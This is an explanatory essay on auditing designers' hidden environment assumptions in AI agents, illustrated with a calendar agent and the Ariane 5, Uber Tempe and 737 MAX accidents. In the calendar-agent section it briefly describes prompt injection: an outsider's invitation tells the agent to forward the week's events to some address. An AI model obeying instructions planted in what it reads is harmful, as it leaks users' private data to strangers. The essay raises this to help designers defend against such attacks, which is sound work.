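# Auditing designers' hidden assumptions about the environment in deployed AI agents

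## What is a hidden assumption about the environment, and how does it get into an agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools over several steps, with limited human direction. The tools might be a search engine, a mail account, a company database or a command line. The system runs in a loop in which the model plans, calls a tool, and uses the result to plan again. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes agents as observing their surroundings through narrow windows, such as one screenshot or one tool output at a time.

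The people who build an agent fill in the rest. They design for the users they expect, the kinds of data they expect, and the people they expect the agent to affect through its tools, often without noticing that they have decided anything. When the agent encounters someone or something they didn't expect, it can cause harm even though every part of it works as designed. Auditing for hidden assumptions means looking for these unnoticed decisions, preferably before they lead to harm. The vocabulary for this predates language models and comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system has to achieve in the world.

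### Environment, specification and requirement

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a machine's environment as the part of the world that the machine will interact with and where people will observe and evaluate its effects. For software that controls a lift, the environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. For an AI agent, it is everything outside the agent that affects it or that it affects: users, other people, data, software, organisations and physical surroundings. An environment assumption is a statement about the environment that must be true for the agent to do its job safely.

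Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account of why such statements matter in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave's own summary of that paper is that, for requirements, the environment is the only thing that counts. The account needs three terms, for which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives short definitions:

- R, the requirement, is what the customer wants to be true of the environment because of the machine.
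- S, the specification, is a condition that engineers can implement directly and that supports R.
- K, the domain knowledge or domain assumptions, is what holds in the environment whatever the machine does.

The task is to find a K and an S from which R follows. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) writes this as

K, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce R from K and S together.

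Jackson's lift example shows how much R depends on K. R is that the car stops at the floor. The software can only switch a motor and read a sensor, so S is that it runs the motor upwards until the floor's sensor comes on, then switches the motor off. K is that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch short. Now suppose a worn brake lets the car coast for 12 inches. The software still does what S requires and will pass any test against S, but the passengers face a step of nearly four inches. The deduction of R from S and K is still valid, but K is now false, so the deduction no longer guarantees R, although R may still hold on some days by luck.

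Jackson requires R to follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment, so a reader can test a design by attempting the deduction. If the deduction works only with a fact that is not in K, the design relies on that fact and nobody has written it down. A hidden assumption is an assumption about the environment that the design relies on but nobody has stated or checked.

Engineers may miss a fact because it lies well outside what they take to be their subject. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car that releases its own handbrake. The designers reason that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, so the controller can release the brake whenever the engine speed rises. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake can come off when the driver doesn't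 want to move.

### A calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent simple enough to analyze completely. It is meant to resolve scheduling conflicts after each edit to a user's calendar. It has three tools: one lists all events with their details, one updates an event, and one sends an email to an address.

In their example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which conflicts with a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The email telling colleagues about the change also discloses the appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool does what it should.

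Doshi and colleagues then use hazard analysis to derive requirements for the agent. One is that the agent must promptly notify all other attendees whenever it updates an event. The matching specification calls for one email to every attendee directly after each update. This specification ensures the requirement is met only if K contains at least these statements: the event lists everyone who means to come, each address reaches the right person, and people read their mail before the meeting. If Bob is on a flight until three, he misses the meeting even though the agent meets its specification.

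Other assumptions in the same small design concern the people and the text around it:

- **About users:** the person who approves a change understands everything that will follow from approving it.
- **About inputs:** the title of an event contains nothing that its owner would want to keep from colleagues.
- **About other actors:** people who send invitations want to arrange a meeting.

The leak breaks the second of these, and very likely the first, because the question the user answered was about a time and didn't mention an email. The assumption about other actors fails when an outsider sends an invitation whose description contains a command, such as to forward the week's events to some address. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions placed in material it reads.

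Van Lamsweerde would call the statements about users and other actors "expectations", which are assumptions about how people should behave that the software cannot enforce. These may need action outside the software, such as a written procedure.

### Where the assumptions lodge

Developers tend to keep a model's standing instructions, its system prompt, short in the hope that the model will fill the gaps with common sense. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips and describing products), left different subsets out of the prompts, and checked whether the outputs still met them. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share fell to 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations.

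Conditional requirements matter most here, because each condition describes something the environment may contain, such as a traveller who needs a visa. A developer who doesn't think of that traveller won't write an instruction about visas. Even when a model meets a requirement the prompt omits, it may not do so reliably after an update. When Yang and colleagues moved from one version of a model to another, 5.9% of the omitted requirements regressed by more than 20%, almost twice the share among stated ones. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem either, since performance fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and versions of Llama 3, so current models probably have higher success rates. I expect the gap between conditional and other requirements to persist in newer models, since a corner case is hard to guess from a prompt that doesn't hint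 at it.

**Tool permissions.** The calendar agent's email tool accepts any address, and its listing tool returns every event, although a scheduling conflict usually involves only two. Whoever grants these permissions makes assumptions about who the agent will email and what it will do with the extra events. Permissions also carry assumptions about the tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, has only minimal, optional labels for what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues want to make such labels compulsory, and they think a firm can probably trust the labels on its in-house tools. That is also an assumption about the environment, though a stated one. They add that an open market of tools would need further safeguards.

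**Training data.** When designers choose a model's training data, they also choose the environment it learns to fit. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) identifies training set selection as a typical point where assumptions about the context of use stay implicit. The effect can be seen when coding agents run. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reports agents that configured connections to other software based on what they had learned in training, when they could have used their tools to examine the actual system.

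Asking the user to confirm a risky action is a safeguard only if the user pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The 97% figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because most of the requests were probably harmless and the company published the figure in support of its own automatic mode. Still, a designer who relies on confirmation assumes that the user would refuse the one bad request, and a high approval rate doesn't support that assumption.

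The choice of when to ask contains assumptions as well. Doshi and colleagues mention the option of requiring confirmation for emails to external recipients and skipping it for internal ones. On its own, that rule would have let the email about the medical appointment go out, because the recipients were colleagues. (Their design also blocks private data from emails outright, which would have caught it.)

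A developer's assumption can fail because of how a firm sets up the agent. A developer may picture one person with one calendar. If a firm then connects the agent to a calendar that a manager shares with two assistants, the person who clicks "yes" is no longer the person whose appointment it is. Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, give the simpler example of a business program that stops and displays an error message, which depends on a human being there to deal with it. If a firm runs the program overnight, nobody is there. An assumption can also be effectively hidden from the customer because, as they point out, developers may state it in code or documents that the customer never sees.

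### Assumptions that nobody held

A learned component can contain an assumption that nobody made. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test an automated braking system that combined a trained pedestrian detector with a conventional brake controller. They varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and walking direction. The car failed to brake properly in cases that included small children, bad weather and people crossing from left to right.

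The system's safety depended, at least in part, on the direction in which pedestrians crossed. An engineer might have worried in advance about children and rain, but probably none believed that pedestrians cross only from right to left. Interviewing the designers would therefore not have revealed the dependence, whatever its cause, because they had no such belief to report.

This is a reason to define an environment assumption by what must be true, and to leave open who believed it. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) draw on philosophy to reach a similar view. They treat an assumption as a premise in an argument, count a practitioner's actions as arguments too, and accept that an analyst may infer a premise the practitioner never consciously used. However, the analyst can mistakenly attribute to a design a premise it does not need.

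Learned components also make the deduction from K and S harder, because nobody has written S down. Bennaceur and colleagues note that S is often underspecified when a system learns its behaviour from data. Doshi and colleagues address this by having a separate program inspect each tool call and block those that break the rules. The model is still as opaque as before, but people can now reason from an explicit S.

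### False at the start, false later, or dismissed

Some assumptions about the environment are already false on the day of release. Cars already had air conditioning when the imagined handbrake controller was installed, and some calendars already contained medical appointments.

Other assumptions start out true. Programs that stored years as two digits, an example from Harel and colleagues, relied on every date beginning with "19", which was true for decades. The system itself can also make an assumption false. Jackson warns that a new system changes human habits in ways that are very hard to predict, so K has to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises a study of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users shift from checking each action towards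 approving automatically, although they interrupt more often when something looks unusual. The assumption that the user checks every action may thus pass an audit at launch and become false some months later, partly because the agent has been doing well.

Harel and colleagues also mention considerations that people weighed and wrongly dismissed without documenting why. The developer of a calendar agent may well have thought of hostile invitations and decided that nobody would bother to attack an office calendar. If no record of that reasoning survives, a later reader cannot tell the decision from an oversight, and will not know to reconsider it when the firm gives the agent access to contracts.

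Ruling out some conditions is often sensible. Van Lamsweerde's example is the assumption that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees. Bennaceur and colleagues count a failure in simulation against the requirement only if the scenario lies within the conditions the system is meant for. Extreme fog falls outside those conditions, and they take a failure there as a sign that the team has not defined the conditions well enough. This filter spares engineers from chasing absurd cases, but it can also remove an inconvenient case from the results when that case still occurs on the road.

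### The designer's assumption and the agent's guess

Research on AI agents also uses "false assumption" for a mistake the agent makes while running. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), the agent treats a pattern from earlier experience as universally true and does not verify it in the current task. In a typical case from *ACCORD* (2026), an agent told to delete a payment card across several applications deletes it in one and never inspects the others. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), agents switch on captions in a phone's settings without checking which device is playing the film.

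These are guesses made in a single run, and the same agent might look first on another run, whereas the designer's assumption is present in every run. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent could have found the missing information with the tools it had. *Implicit Intelligence* restricts its analysis of failures to cases where the agent could have done so through documented actions, so it describes failures to look.

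Jackson's lift shows the opposite case, in which the software cannot get the information it needs. Suppose the customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No software can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because nothing connects a button press to a particular person. The calendar agent's three tools likewise give it no way to learn whether Bob has read his email. A more capable model may guess less and check more often, but it still won't be able to find this out with those tools.

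A designer may leave out a check because "the model will look it up", and the model may then guess. The designer's assumption is about the agent rather than the environment, but the two kinds of assumption would be hard to tell apart in a log of the incident.

### What an audit has to do

An audit has to find the assumption, judge whether it matters, and check whether it holds.

A hidden assumption is hard to find, partly because the search has no natural end. Jackson observes that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and Harel and colleagues note that almost every line of program code contains hidden assumptions. Auditors also cannot count on good records. Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 machine-learning practitioners, who tended to deal with assumptions reactively and record them vaguely.

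Van Lamsweerde describes a procedure for judging assumptions, called obstacle analysis. The analyst looks for concrete circumstances that would make the assumption false and asks experts in the field how likely and how serious each one is. In the handbrake example, this leads to the air conditioning, which is a critical obstacle and, in summer, a very likely one. Many assumptions will not be worth this effort. Harel and colleagues stress that hidden assumptions often keep a design simple and cheap, and that discussing them has drawbacks too.

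Checking an assumption requires evidence from the environment, because the design documents record only what the designers believed. For the calendar agent, an auditor could read a sample of real event titles, measure whether approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the question, and count the outsiders who can add events to the calendar. If an assumption is false, the team can document it and warn the people it affects, or change the system so that it no longer depends on the assumption. For example, if the calendar agent's notification template only had room for the meeting's old and new times, the designers would not need to assume anything about what people write in the titles of their other appointments.

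## What had designers ruled out before three well-investigated accidents?

Official accident investigations contain some of the most detailed accounts of how an assumption about the environment got into a design and stayed there, because the investigators could read the code, recover the recorders and question the people responsible. The accidents in this section involved a rocket, a self-driving test car and an airliner. None involved a language model, but they are relevant to agents because in each case the designers had ruled out something that an agent's designers can also rule out: an input, a person in the surroundings, or a way the user might behave.

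### Ariane 5: a value that could not get too large

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its flight sequence began, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number.

The number came from the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's movements and sends the measurements to the main computer, which steers. Ariane 5 used almost the same unit as its predecessor, Ariane 4, with almost the same software. One part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and no use for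 the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The value stayed safely below this limit on Ariane 4 because the rocket gained little horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

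At 36.7 seconds the value exceeded the limit in the backup unit, and a fraction of a second later in the active unit, which ran identical software. Each unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required after any software error. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause an error of this kind and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those values in range. They were wrong about the horizontal bias, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check.

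Some people had therefore stated the assumption, and project partners at several contractual levels had agreed on it. But the source code gave no justification for it, and the Board concluded that the amount of documentation had "essentially obscured" it from outside reviewers, though nobody had meant to hide it. The Board gave even more weight to the partners' joint decision to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The partners had the trajectory, and the software engineers knew the limit of the number format. Someone had to compare the two to find the problem, but the requirements gave nobody a reason to do so.

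The tests had the same omission. The supplier tested the unit under harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would impose, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Testers cannot reproduce a launch on the ground, but they could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals while rotating it on a turntable, and the Board was confident that this would have exposed the fault. Engineers later simulated complete flights many times, but with a software model in place of the real unit. They had planned to include the real unit but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered it fully qualified by the supplier's tests.

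The evidence for the cause is unusually strong for an accident. Investigators recovered both units and read their memories, and they reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual trajectory. The Board's recommendations closely resemble an assumption audit. It told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight code and its justification documents about values coming from the equipment, and to give those documents the same attention as the code. It also wanted outsiders to take part in the reviews, and reviewers to examine the substance of an argument instead of confirming that a verification had been done.

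### Tempe: a person crossing where there was no crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

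The car's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of following the lane. The software gave no goal to an object classed as "other", which it treated as stationary, or to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

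The woman's class changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
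| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked a woman walking steadily across the road for more than four seconds, but Uber's software never predicted that she would continue. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. At that point, only braking harder than the designers allowed could have prevented a collision. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared violent stops after false alarms. By then hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown.

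The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But the investigators also note that the software could predict that somebody would cross in the middle of a block if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian and measured their movement. In Tempe it never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so giving pedestrians a "crossing" goal would not have been enough on its own. The investigators list the missing goal as one of three reasons for the wrong prediction, along with the misclassification and the discarded positions.

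Uber later changed how the software handled all of this and removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Because that version included all the changes, the simulation doesn't show how much the exclusion of jaywalkers contributed to the crash.

Uber's training staff knew that people jaywalk, and they trained new operators on a closed course with motorised dummies as jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers while the car was driving itself, and Uber's cars had driven this particular route about 50,000 times. On the street itself, a brick pattern between the lanes looked like a footpath, and four signs on the central strip prohibited crossing. Cities seldom prohibit something that nobody does, so the signs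 suggested that people crossed there, although a designer could take them as a reason to expect nobody.

The group had no safety division or formal safety plan, so it lacked the most obvious place to record such an assumption. It was explicit about a different assumption. Its procedures required the operator to watch the road, keep hands and feet near the controls, and take over in an emergency, and the emergency design depended on the operator doing so.

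On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But it also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber itself had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months up to February 2018, although it rarely looked at the videos. During that period it also reduced the crew from two to one.

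Road testing did not reveal the missing goal. Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the car in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and the test car never hit a person. An auditor working from that list would have learned nothing about jaywalkers, because routine encounters with them had ended harmlessly. Perhaps the software had classified those people consistently, or an operator had braked in time.

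### The 737 MAX: a pilot who responds within seconds

Boeing's designers, by contrast, had thought about their user and written their assumptions down. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

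One faulty sensor reading was enough to activate MCAS, an automated flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and all 346 people on the two aircraft died.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the company rated this hazard "major", meaning that it involved extra workload or reduced control but was less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed, and it depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would trim away the extra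 force on the controls immediately and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. These assumptions matched the guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and Boeing used them for all its models.

"Immediately" had a number attached. An international panel of regulators traced it in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review. FAA guidance often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move by

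4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which, on this reasoning, a pilot could easily overcome.

The guidance was for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. The panel traced the three-second figure to a 1968 circular, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and found no study that supported either figure. It did find FAA experiments in which private pilots took many seconds and sometimes minutes to respond to malfunctions, and a NASA study in which working airline pilots took much longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. A manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it chose one shorter than a second.

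Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, and the pilots felt the force on the control column and could see the trim wheel turning. But the test didn't simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this in reality. On the accident flights, the same false reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had tested whether pilots could deal with a runaway stabiliser, but the crews on the accident flights first had to work out that they had one. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response, coupled with the repeated activations, "turned out to be incorrect".

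KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report PT. Lion Mentari Airlines Boeing 737-8 (MAX); PK-LQP* (2019) describes how a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault the day before the Lion Air crash and landed safely. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit and warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain recognised a runaway stabiliser and switched off the trim motor. According to the NTSB, the first of those movements lasted ten seconds. Even with a third pilot's help, the crew took far longer than four seconds to solve the problem.

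The captain then left both the stick shaker and the switches out of the aircraft's maintenance log, so the next crew took off on the first fatal flight without this evidence against Boeing's assumption.

Regulators and manufacturers had also received a general warning in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry concluded that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a given design. The study called for better ways to validate assumptions about how people respond to failures. Later reviews did not make up for the lack of such methods. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots assessed the change in a simulator and the hazard rating stayed the same. The JATR members found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other, which made its implications hard to recognise.

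After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the signs of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to set the trim switches to "cutout" and leave them there. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the recorded data suggest that the switches were on again when MCAS made its last movement. The new instruction may well have helped the crew find the switches, but it still relied on pilots to respond correctly under great pressure, even though that assumption was in doubt.

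In September 2019 the NTSB addressed seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the regulator to:

- make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed;
- require the same from manufacturers of other large airliners, and notify foreign regulators;
- develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses, and then write those methods into the certification rules.

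The remaining two recommendations were about cockpit tools that would show pilots which action to take first when many alerts appear together. Manufacturers can't avoid making assumptions about pilots, but the NTSB wanted them to have evidence for those assumptions.

### The trouble with hindsight

Hindsight can make all of these assumptions look more careless than they were. The Ariane engineers left three variables unprotected on similar grounds, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board faults their reasoning for only one. Before the launch, an auditor would have seen three similar-looking judgements in a programme whose reviewers had successfully dealt with thousands of problems. The Board said that errors of this type are "obviously not easy to detect". The JATR members likewise count limited imagination and foresight among the human limitations behind aviation accidents in general.

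Accident reports are also a biased sample, because boards of inquiry don't investigate assumptions that held. We can learn from them how a false assumption escaped notice, but not what share of similar-looking assumptions are false, or how much effort an auditor would waste by challenging all of them. The designers also had reasons for what they excluded. Protecting every variable on Ariane would have used up computing capacity. Uber added its braking delay because false alarms were a real problem. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

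It helps to ask whether a check would have seemed worthwhile to someone who did not know the outcome. Testing a reused guidance unit on the new rocket's trajectory clearly would have, since the same kind of test makes sense for any reused part. So would simulating the cause of a failure together with its effect, as Boeing could have done with the faulty sensor. For Tempe, comparing the hazards in the operators' training with the behaviours the software could predict is a sensible check, but its appeal depends more on hindsight because we already know which hazard would have stood out.

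### What the accidents share, and where they differ

In each case, people in or close to the project already had information that contradicted the assumption, or at least cast doubt on it. The Ariane partners had the trajectory, Uber's trainers had jaywalking dummies, and the FAA had its own studies of slow-reacting pilots. An auditor could have made progress by bringing together what different groups knew, without discovering anything new.

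The backups also had weaknesses. Ariane's backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. Uber and Boeing relied on a person to catch the machine's errors, which added an assumption about that person.

The tests failed for different reasons. Ariane's and Boeing's engineers each replaced part of the real situation with a stand-in that lacked the feature that mattered. More realistic tests would probably have helped. Uber was already testing on real streets among real jaywalkers, but the harmless encounters didn't lead it to correct the design.

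The assumptions also differed in whether they had ever been true. Ariane's was true for the rocket it was made for but false for the next one. Uber's was false from the first day on the road. The pilot response times may once have suited crews who watched the autopilot constantly, but nobody could find a study supporting them, so it is hard to say whether they were ever right for ordinary flights.

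For audit design, the most important difference is what people had written down. Having Uber's engineers state whom they expected to meet on the road might have been enough to start an argument with the trainers. Boeing had already written its assumption down plainly, and it was consistent with the regulator's guidance. But the assessment left out the condition that the pilot would be facing a runaway stabiliser and nothing else. An auditor who checked only whether Boeing had documented its assumptions about pilots would have found that it had.

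## Do assumption registries uncover hidden assumptions, or only record known ones?

Boeing had stated what it expected of pilots, but the statement did not lead anyone to test pilots under realistic conditions. Teams can follow up such statements with an assumption registry, a maintained list that gives each assumption an owner, the consequence if it is false, and a way to check it. A registry can help a team manage the assumptions it already knows about, but there is much less evidence that building one reveals assumptions nobody had noticed.

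### Assumption-based planning

The best-known method for building such a list comes from military planning at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps:

1. Find the assumptions in an existing plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would force a change in the plan, and a vulnerable one could plausibly fail.
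3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show that a vulnerable assumption is failing.
4. Plan shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway.

Dewar gives the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant's patio. The host assumes the evening will be dry, and a forecast of rain is a signpost. The host also assumes an unreliable car will reach the restaurant. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand about borrowing theirs is a hedging action.

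A host planning an evening can list assumptions they already know they are making, such as those about the weather and the car. The assumption that the guest likes seafood may never make the list, even though it could ruin the evening. Dewar argues that the method helps to find such hidden assumptions in four ways. It includes techniques for searching a plan. It gives people who took no part in the planning a list to read, and they may notice what is missing. It draws attention to assumptions that the plan creates, as when a company chooses a novel way of manufacturing and comes to depend on stable interest rates. And it makes an organisation revisit assumptions that were once explicit but are now taken for granted.

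According to Dewar, a typical application uncovers at least one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. In late 2000, for example, his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback but agreed that it would be prudent to think about a downturn, though the market fell before the company had fully done so.

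His surprise is decent evidence that the assumption was hidden from him. But "one or two" is an estimate by one of the method's developers, who concedes that the number of surprises it has prevented is hard to measure. The people who spotted the boom were also outsiders, so their outside perspective may have helped as much as the list did.

### Leading indicators

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, adapted RAND's method to engineering in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015). She starts from the view that organisations usually drift towards a major accident as they relax their safeguards under pressure. Her example is the 1984 gas release at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant's operators had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool and raised the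 threshold of the temperature alarm to match. An audit two years earlier had recorded most of the practices that led directly to the release, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

Industry has spent decades looking for general warning signs, such as a backlog of maintenance, and Leveson thinks it has made little progress. She proposes to derive the signs from the assumptions on which a particular system's safety depends. She takes most of her terms from RAND:

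- A leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption is failing or has become more likely to fail.
- A shaping action keeps an assumption true, usually through design. One example is an interlock that forces two events to happen in the right order.
- A hedging action prepares for an assumption to fail. Regular audits are one example, since they can reveal that operators have stopped following a procedure.
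- A signpost is a change that designers can foresee, such as new construction on the site, together with a planned response. (Dewar uses the word more broadly, for any sign that an assumption is in trouble.)
- Assumption checking means monitoring the running system and asking whether its assumptions still hold. It can catch changes that nobody planned.

Leveson herself documented the assumptions behind TCAS, a cockpit device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. One requirement is that it must work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. Within five nautical miles, that amounts to

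π × 5² × 0.3 ≈ 24 aircraft.

The stated assumption is that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. The dates let a reader see when it should be checked again. Another stated assumption is that all aircraft carry a working transponder, the radio device that reports their position. TCAS cannot display an aircraft without one, and a new class of small drones that lack transponders could make the assumption false without any change to TCAS.

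For each indicator, Leveson wants the team to record the assumption it belongs to, how and when someone will check the indicator, and what to do if the assumption is false. The team should decide on the action in advance, because people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings.

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows what can happen when nobody checks whether an assumption still holds. The designers of TCAS, a collision-avoidance device, had decided that pilots must follow it if it contradicts the air traffic controller, and they relied on airlines to train pilots to do so. The airline involved had not done this for a long time. Either nobody was responsible for checking, or whoever was responsible did not check. The air traffic system also assumed that two controllers would be on duty, but the control centre had been working with fewer at night for some time. Both assumptions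 had been stated, but nobody responded when they became false.

### Asking whether an assumption could fail

Most risk assessments multiply how bad an event would be by how likely it is. Leveson wants teams to ask instead whether an assumption could fail within the system's lifetime. Her main reason is that likelihood estimates for new systems rest on little evidence. Boeing assumed that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 aircraft would have one failure of a certain kind in 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

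People also tend to judge an event unlikely when they can't think of a cause for it. This is an especially poor guide to hidden assumptions, which are hidden because nobody thought of them. Under Leveson's question, hostile invitations would stay on the calendar agent's list however unlikely they seemed, because an outsider clearly could send one.

Leveson says that a team needs only two categories, possible and impossible, but choosing between them can still require a judgement about likelihood. For example, she would treat a meteorite hitting an aircraft as impossible for practical purposes. She accepts that plausibility stands in for likelihood to some extent, but argues that a rough judgement leaves less room for error than a precise-looking number. She adds that keeping an assumption on the list doesn't commit the team to expensive protection, and that the team can prioritise entries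 by the severity of the possible harm.

A list compiled this way may still be long. When Leveson and others applied an early version of the approach to a new safety authority at NASA, they found 250 risks. Leveson points out that the Space Shuttle programme was already collecting 600 measurements a month, and that NASA could deal with most of the 250 risks without measuring them continually.

### An entry for the calendar agent

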